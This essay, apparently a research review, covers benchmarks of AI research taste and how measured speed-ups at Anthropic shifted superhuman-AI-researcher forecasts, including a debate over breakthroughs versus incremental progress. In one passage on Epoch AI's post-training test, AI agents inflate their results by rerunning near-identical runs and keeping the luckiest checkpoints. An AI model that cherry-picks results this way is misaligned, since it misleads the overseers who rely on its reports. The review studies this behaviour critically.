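*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. After fine-tuning on these pairs, an open model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without fine-tuning. A version that gives its reasons reached 71 percent, so reasoning lowered accuracy less here than it did for GPT-4.1. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 20 to 30 percent.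 Random guessing on a two-way choice would score about 50 percent, so the scoring probably also penalises inconsistent answers.

Leaderboard rankings are noisier than comparisons within a single paper because the entries may come from teams with different compute and starting models, which is why Wen and colleagues did not compare methods across papers. Leakage is also a larger risk, because Mule and colleagues drew their training and test ideas from the same years, though they kept the two sets separate. To check for leakage, they tested the model on 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, and on pairs that Wen's group had collected. They report that the skill carried over to both.

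In both experiments, general-purpose models predicted results poorly, and training on a few thousand recorded outcomes improved them a lot. Fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs improved GPT-4.1 by 25 points with almost no extra compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland had suggested this kind of training task as a way to teach taste. The AI Futures Model doesn't account for such gains, because it assumes taste rises only with effective compute.

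### Popularity and expert opinion as the answer key

TastyBench, a small test from 2025, measures models' taste against citations instead of experimental results. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each proposing a better algorithm for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked them by how many citations they gained per month over 15 months. Models then chose between pairs of papers after reading a summary of each one's core idea, and TastyBench built a second ranking from their choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all failed to reproduce the citation ranking, and longer technical summaries hardly helped. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking when it could read the full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results.

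The models did badly even though these famous papers may well have been in their training data, which should have helped them. But nobody has tried the test on people. Citations also depend on fashion, timing and the authors' reputation, so a researcher with excellent judgment about experiments might do no better.

Research on AI safety often has no experimental outcome to predict, so Baig, Joren and Benton used expert opinion in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That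 left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77 percent of the time. The models agreed with them about 41 to 60 percent of the time, and only the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, narrowly scored above the range expected from guessing. Even that lead is uncertain, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so the 92 pairs carry less information than 92 independent ones would. Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48 percent at the lowest effort setting to 60 percent at the highest.

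The 77 percent figure comes from unusually easy pairs. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Recordings of the discussions show that in 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23 percent they expected different results, for instance about whether a technique would generalise, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Only the disagreements about expected results concern taste as the takeoff models use the term, and experiments could settle many of them.

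Some of the models' errors have little to do with research either. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Contrary to the scoring guide, the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

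### Choosing the next step

In Anthropic's next-step test, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better step than a researcher's mistaken one 64 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the test used 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged which step was better.

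Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Opus 4.6 won 55 percent and Opus 4.7 won 59 percent, so the rise to 64 percent in April 2026 was fairly steady.

To check whether the judge favoured AI, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong. The models won only about 20 percent of the time. If the two sets are typical of bad and good human moves, and a share q of a researcher's moves are bad, Mythos Preview would beat the human on 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of all moves. That is more than half only when q is above 68 percent, and an Anthropic researcher presumably makes bad moves much less often than that.

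The comparison depends on a Claude judge whose standards nobody has checked against human ones. Hindsight may also mislead, since the outcome of a step doesn't always show whether it was sensible. Still, this is the only one of the tests that draws on everyday work at a frontier company. Because the sessions are private, leakage through public papers is unlikely.

### Why the tests disagree

| What counts as the right answer | Size | Human experts | Best AI without task training | AI after training on outcomes |
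|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method that won in the same paper | 1,585 pairs | 49% (on 45 pairs) | about 52% | 77% |
| The method higher on a leaderboard | 869 pairs | not tested | 61% | 77% |
| The paper that gained citations faster | 38 papers | not tested | weak correlation | not tested |
| The proposal that a confident expert preferred | 92 pairs | 77% | 60% | not tested |
| A better next step than a researcher's wrong turn | 129 moments | | 64% | not tested |
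| A better next step than a researcher's strong move | 127 moments | | about 20% | not tested |

Human experts score 49 percent in one row and 77 percent in another. The gap by itself shows little, because the two groups work in different fields and judged different material. The scores also measure different things. The 49 percent is how often experts matched what happened, while the 77 percent is how often they matched each other, on pairs that Baig and colleagues had filtered for agreement. High agreement doesn't show that experts are right, since researchers who read the same papers can share a mistaken opinion.

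An AI that foresaw results better than any person might therefore do badly on the expert-preference test, because it would choose the proposals that would work over the ones experts prefer. Scores on the test also have a ceiling below 100 percent. If the researcher behind a label and the researchers who checked it are equally reliable, their 77 percent agreement means that each matches the underlying expert view on about 87 percent of the pairs. A model that knew that view perfectly would score 87 percent. Under the same assumption, Fable 5's score of 60 percent corresponds to matching the expert view on 64 percent of the pairs.

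Differences in training explain more of the disagreement. Both 77 percent scores for AI come from models that were trained on thousands of recorded outcomes, and the models in the other rows had no such training. Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest they had picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, which is little data for training.

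The tests also differ in difficulty. A model's next step is judged against what the researcher actually did, which may be excellent. In the other tests, the options are methods or proposals that differ in quality by unknown amounts, except where the testers selected for a large gap.

### From judging to inventing

A model that judges finished ideas well may still be unable to produce one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by Epoch AI that covers the whole process from idea to result. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and was told to invent a method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. The benchmark for success was SDPO, a method invented by humans that the models had not seen. SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), lets a model learn from the text of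 an error message instead of only from whether its attempt passed or failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain but slowed training. At equal training time, the legitimate part of the method achieved 15 percent of the gain, and that part seems to copy earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents then made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". For a company, this would be a failure of taste as well as honesty, since learning from results requires telling a real gain from noise. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check everything, which removes much of the advantage of automated research.

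Epoch AI also got an unplanned test of leakage, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably read the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest, using a method based on a partial copy of SDPO that it did not credit, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper's text. So part of the shortfall comes from carrying out ideas, and Sol's 15 percent doesn't measure taste alone. But deciding when to persist is part of taste, and Fable 5.1 dropped the right idea because of weak evidence.

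In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the same habit with a different method. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's input data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a conference scale of 1 to 6.

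The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, so they began with reasonable ideas. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, got weak results and abandoned them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both rated their own papers as rejects. In the takeoff models' terms, the agents chose acceptable directions, then designed weak experiments and read too much into the results.

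The model was better at judging the finished papers than at doing the research. A copy of it that could see only the paper acted as reviewer, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, but mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a training signal for research. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

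The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same failures. Blind review would have been noisy too. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

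Agents look far better when somebody else has set the goal and decided how to score it. On Anthropic's standard exercise of speeding up a small training program, Claude went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models tested fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning problems in which agents have to design their own experiments and measures of success. Novelty alone doesn't help much. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and scientific tasks, scores originality and improvement over the best known solution separately. Some agents found original approaches, but these were too fragile to give large improvements.

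### Which scores could set the parameters of a takeoff model

The AI Futures Model needs to know how much the best human researchers' choices are worth compared with the median researcher's, where AI stands on that scale today, and how far it moves with each doubling of effective compute. A percentage of correct choices is none of these. Converting it takes the simple selection model used earlier for the limits of foresight, where a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true quality of ideas:

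accuracy on random pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score of 64.4 percent against the language researchers corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. If it chose from 100 ideas of moderately varied quality, its pick would be worth 2.7 times as much as a random one. The researchers scored at chance, so their picks would be worth no more than random ones. On the AI Futures Model's scale, where each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would then be 2.3 standard deviations above the median researcher, or about the best in a hundred. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's original parameters, AI doesn't reach even the median researcher's taste until about May 2030.

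It is implausible that a 2025 system had the taste of a star researcher, because stronger models have since failed to turn good ideas into good research. Converting the system's accuracy on pairs of papers into an estimate of its taste fails at several points. Pairs from published papers are not a random sample of the ideas a company considers, because most failures are never published. With only 45 pairs, the system's choice could be worth anywhere from 1 to 5 times a random one. The same accuracy would make its choice worth about 20 times a random one in a pool of 10,000 ideas that differ more in value, and none of these tests measures how much ideas differ.

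Anthropic's next-step series comes closest to measuring the taste slope, since it tests several generations of models on the same 129 moments. A rise from 51 to 64 percent is a shift of about a third of a standard deviation in the quality gap between two suggestions, whereas the taste slope uses standard deviations between researchers. Converting one to the other would require several researchers of known quality to face the same 129 decisions. Outsiders would also need to know each model's effective compute. Without this information, the series is evidence that taste is improving, but not of how fast it is improving in the takeoff model's units.

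The expert-preference benchmark could show when AI matches the opinions of safety researchers, which would help with delegating some of their work. It can't show that AI has better taste than they do, because a judge with better taste would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The Epoch AI experiment uses the most suitable unit, a share of the gain from a human method, but it covers only one method and doesn't separate taste from execution.

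A company could build a much better test from its ordinary work. Before a batch of experiments, it would ask median researchers, its best researchers and several generations of AI models to rank the same list of planned experiments. It would then run a random sample from the whole list, including experiments that nobody favoured, and repeat a few to measure the noise. The value of a judge's choices would be the average gain from the experiments that judge ranked highest, divided by the average gain of the whole sample. Comparing these values would show the spread among human researchers, where each AI model falls within it and, given the models' effective compute, the slope of taste against effective compute. The results could not leak, because they would not exist yet. The test would have to be large, though. Distinguishing a judge who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is right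 65 percent takes roughly 1,500 pairs of experiments for each, if they answer different questions.

Ranking a list covers only part of taste, so the company would also need to test people and models that think of their own experiments. It could adapt the design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to spend eight hours making the same fine-tuning script run faster with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up that reflects both coding and judgment. To isolate judgment, an experimenter would give everyone the same coding agent and the same number of GPU-hours, change only who decides what to run, and compare progress per GPU-hour. TasteVal already separates the model that plans from the agent that codes, but a takeoff model would also need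 results from human planners of different ability on the same tasks.

Such a test used to take a lot of work, with 103 hours behind each unpublished idea. It needs less human work as agents take over the engineering, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did almost entirely without help. The test also has to stay difficult, because one that the next model solves completely can't be used to measure the rate of improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in a METR capability update, report that AI's research-related abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Experiments at frontier scale would still not be feasible, so even a good test would measure taste only in small experiments, where a wrong choice wastes the least compute.

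## What measured speed-ups have done to the forecasts

No test yet measures AI's research taste in the units takeoff models use, so forecasters have looked instead at how much faster AI research is going. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast three times in 2026 based on such evidence. By November, everyone who signed the update expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027.

The AI Futures Model multiplies taste by experiment throughput, so software progress could double because a company runs twice as many experiments or because it chooses them twice as well. This makes it hard to infer taste from a speed-up. But if AI's taste is still weak, the speed-up must come from execution, and its size shows how much a company gains by testing human ideas faster.

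### Faster coding: the April and August revisions

The first revision, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was about coding. The length of software tasks that AI can complete was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the task length he requires of an Automated Coder from three years to one. Lifland's median for that milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists no change to research taste, only unspecified minor changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff parameters.

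By August the forecasters wanted an alternative to task length, partly because nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other anchors, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

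Present uplift is the least certain of these inputs. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a controlled trial of open-source developers. In that trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 percent for one group and 4 percent for another, though both estimates were statistically compatible with no effect. Developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less likely to take part, so the true gain is probably larger.

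After weighing all the anchors, Kokotajlo put his median for the Automated Coder at November 2027, Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. Some of them also adjusted their taste parameters slightly. A change to the model's structure made very fast takeoffs less likely, because a company in the model must now train a new system before it benefits from better methods.

### METR's study of Anthropic

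The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

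The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

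When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the first is right, part of the acceleration is a measurement artefact.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

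Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers. The trend in the index is public, but estimates of algorithmic progress and much of the evidence for AI's share are not. Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

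Anthropic's own figures were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private August estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. But both estimates used Anthropic's data.

The interviews suggest that much of the gain came from execution. One researcher said that coding and starting an experiment used to take a day or two for some ideas, and that he now tries more of them. Others described AI writing experiment code and monitoring runs, and some give agents ten ideas at once. In these accounts, people still supply the ideas, and AI lets them test more of them.

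### From twice the pace to 1.7 times

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical rate. Attributing 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure. The same share gives an AI-driven pace between about 1.2 and 2.6 for METR's plausible range, and 1.3 for the all-developer figure.

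The 1.7 covers all AI progress, unlike a progress multiplier. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, it has to improve about 2.05 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half, it has to improve 2.4 times as fast.

At the AI Futures Model's median values, a 2.05-fold gain from execution alone would require roughly ten times the coding labour, after discounting for people working in parallel. The same gain would require seven times the labour if AI also had the taste of a median researcher, which raises the company's average taste by about 12 percent. Nobody has measured coding labour precisely enough to distinguish a sevenfold increase from a tenfold one, so the observed pace is about equally consistent with AI having or lacking useful taste.

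The measurement does help estimate the gain from unlimited coding labour, for which the model's 90 percent interval starts at 2. If a limited amount of extra labour has already made software progress about twice as fast, the gain from unlimited labour must be well above 2. A company can then make more progress through faster execution, without better ideas, than the lowest values in that interval allow.

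### Why staff report larger gains

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index shows. The geometric mean of their estimates was a fourfold productivity gain in an internal survey that the company published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By October, estimates in informal Slack polls had reached 12-fold.

Even if the fourfold figure were exactly right, progress would speed up much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a simple formula:

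speed of software progress = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, making labour four times as fast makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. Training compute accounts for the remaining third of AI progress and grows at its old pace, so overall progress is only about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research considers exponents on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress between about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

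The fourfold figure is also ambiguous. The formula's input is how much faster people would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to make up for losing AI. An employee may instead report how long this week's work would have taken by hand. If AI made ten charts she would never have made herself, she can truthfully report a large speed-up even though the charts added little. Redwood Research's own guess in the spring was that AI sped up labour about 1.55-fold, which the formula converts to overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

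Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much labour must speed up to double overall progress. By her estimate, software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the uplift needed today at perhaps tenfold. She finds it striking that this is close to the staff's figure of 12, though the polls are too informal to confirm it.

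### Taste in the November forecast

In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that an SAR would arrive before 2029. His version of the model had also given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They used several methods to date the SAR:

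| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate research taste at the recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold AI-driven pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

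Taste is central to two of these methods, but neither uses a new measurement of it. The first assumes that taste rises with general capability, so faster progress on benchmarks brings better taste sooner. At the model's median slope, AI needs about 200 times as much effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to that of the best in a thousand. If effective compute previously grew tenfold a year, that would have taken 2.3 years, and at 1.9 times that pace it takes 1.2. AI's present taste matters nearly as much, since each standard deviation it falls below the forecasters' guess delays the SAR by about five months.

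Research taste also probably does not improve as fast as this index. AECI consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, and companies can train models most easily on tasks of that kind. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast on those tests but no faster at choosing experiments, the first method would give a date that is much too early.

The last method keeps the model's parameter ranges and discards every simulation that does not match the observed pace of progress. In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The surviving simulations usually put AI's present taste higher than the simple extrapolation of taste does, which is partly why this method gives the earliest date. Its estimate of AI's present taste is based only on the pace of progress.

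That level of taste is hard to reconcile with the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents abandoned sound ideas after weak experiments, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. Filtering is also risky when the observation was so unlikely under the original model, because the few simulations that match it may have the wrong combination of parameters, or the model may lack something important. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

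Also requiring a 1.2-fold pace in May 2026 made the forecast slower, because an AI-driven speed-up that was already noticeable in May must have grown to 1.7 more gradually than it did in most of the surviving simulations.

### Behind AI 2027 and ahead of it

The November update puts reality about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, because a model that roughly reproduces the scenario reaches a 1.7-fold pace in April 2027. Other comparisons put reality behind the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75 percent in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

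If the world has moved at 75 percent of the scenario's pace since April 2025, it would be where the scenario was in June 2026 by November 2026. The two comparisons are therefore about ten months apart.

The grading averages many things, including benchmark scores, revenue and company valuations, and the February grades covered only 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, against a predicted 85. AI's speed-up of software research, the item closest to METR's subject, was also behind schedule. If both comparisons are right, AI's contribution to research must have grown very quickly during 2026, but it is also possible that 1.7 is too high.

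### Doubts about the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experiment compute may explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate budget. By Redwood Research's formula, twice the expected experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly bought more, because chips for experiments become more valuable when researchers get more done. If so, AI caused some of the purchases, but a takeoff on fixed hardware could not repeat the extra progress, because that progress depended on chips.

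He also finds the reported uplifts implausible. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 percent of its experiment compute to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep using frontier AI. By the same formula, that implies AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI's researchers would still have had the older GPT-5.2, and losing AI altogether would presumably have been a greater loss.

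Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Its public models have nearly caught up, although its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI help decided which company leads, one with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He concedes that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models.

Tadepalli's broadest objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think an SAR would still lack data from other fields, and the study does not address that.

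Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below half. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

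## Does AI progress come from rare breakthroughs or many small advances?

In METR's interviews at Anthropic, people supplied the ideas and AI helped test them faster. How long this speed-up can last depends on what kind of ideas AI progress needs. If small improvements to existing methods are enough, AI can find and test thousands of them with ordinary taste. If progress also needs an occasional new method, faster testing may use up the improvements that current methods allow, and further progress would then have to wait for a new method.

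### Where the line falls

AI researchers' use of the word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. An idea can be called a breakthrough, or paradigm shift, if it opens a line of further improvements that the old method did not allow. An increment improves a method without adding much to what researchers can try next. The size of the initial gain doesn't determine which of the two an idea is, because a breakthrough may look modest at first.

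The Transformer is clearly a breakthrough by this test. It relates all the words in a passage to one another directly, whereas the older LSTM processes them in order. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It also gave researchers new parts to improve. For example, rotary position encodings give a Transformer information about word order, which an LSTM already gets by processing words in sequence.

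Learning-rate schedules, the rules for changing the learning rate during training, are an example of small advances. Gundlach and colleagues found negligible differences in efficiency among common schedules, although a good schedule makes training more stable.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to classify. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and save computation by using only a few of them for each word. Anthropic lists them beside the Transformer as a paradigm-shifting idea. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier studies, estimate a gain of about twofold at any scale, which is typical of an increment. The idea did lead to a small line of further improvements, as developers found better ways to scale up the number of experts, but on this evidence it is a large increment.

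### The incremental case

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude can already do much of this work. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one debugging flag in about two hours, a job that would normally take two to three days. Favaro and Clark add that large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. They conclude that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would set the direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

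Their description of everyday research fits the history of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, contestants have set 77 records since May 2024 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, a 32-fold speed-up. The average record cut the time by less than 5 percent. Muon, a new training algorithm that came from original research on the contest's code, cut it by 21 percent, about 7 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the contestants started from GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so the contest shows only how far small advances can go after a breakthrough.

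One weakness in Anthropic's argument is that breakthroughs can be rare and still important. A single breakthrough every seven years could account for most of the progress if the smaller advances in between only refine it.

Compounding acceleration doesn't follow either. Suppose setting direction takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and Claude does everything else. Each researcher can then steer 20 times as much work, but that increase happens only once. If Claude's taste never improves, gains in its other skills can raise that multiple only if people also need less time to set direction. In the standard equation, a one-time rise in research effort speeds up software progress at first, but the effect fades as ideas get harder to find. Favaro and Clark also report that Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The company must therefore choose among them, which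 takes taste.

Favaro and Clark also suggest that AI may eventually acquire taste, just as it learned to explain jokes. That would make the argument much stronger, but it would no longer be an argument that AI can do without taste.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, sees AI research as more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. He gives at least a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He accepts that an uncreative AI would improve itself more slowly than one with new ideas. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he says there is little evidence on paradigm-shifting insights, but adds that such insights are relatively rare.

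### The case that a few ideas carry the trend

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but slowly. An AI agent picks fast but only up to a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here h and a are human and agent effort, each multiplied by the rate at which that kind of worker finds apples. Suppose the tree has 100 apples, agents can reach the lowest 60, and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. Agents can then pick the 30 low apples that remain, but only people can pick the other 20, however many agents the company runs. A better model that could reach 80 apples would pick ten more, leaving ten for people.

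Each generation of models therefore gives a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could improve a well-tuned algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they stopped finding many more improvements. They cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training about 11 percent faster. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

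The tree in this model never grows, though Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in practice each human discovery makes room for more discoveries by agents. A breakthrough would make room for many more by adding a branch with both low and high apples. AI could strip the new branch much faster than people would, but that alone wouldn't make the next branch appear sooner.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has made the best-known recent case for the importance of new ideas. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling for AI. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the most basic problem was that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the field had more companies than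 ideas. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. He also expected diminishing returns from copying a star researcher, because research benefits from people who think differently.

Sutskever's company depends on finding such ideas, so he is not a neutral judge. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but that "something important" would still be missing. That claim is hard to test because the faster progress of 2026 is compatible with it.

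Anthropic also considers a future in which more compute and data can't produce great research judgment, so further progress requires replacing the Transformer. It thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a similar possibility a 30 percent weight in *AI 2027*.

### How much a few ideas explain

Studies that measure ideas by the training compute they save disagree widely about the Transformer. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a curve to the results of about 230 models. They estimate that better algorithms saved a factor of 22,000 in compute between 2014 and 2023, and that the Transformer saved a factor of 7.2. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer accounts for 20 percent of the total gain. The 95 percent interval for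 its factor, 3.3 to 45.7, would put its share between 12 and 38 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gain at 2023 compute levels to the Transformer. Their estimate of the total gain, 3,360-fold, is lower than the other study's, but most of the disagreement over the Transformer's share comes from their much higher estimate of how much the Transformer contributed, 352-fold. The table gives the share for each combination of the two studies' figures.

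| Total gain from better algorithms | Transformer saves 7.2-fold | Transformer saves 352-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3,360-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 24% | 72% |
| 22,000-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 20% | 59% |

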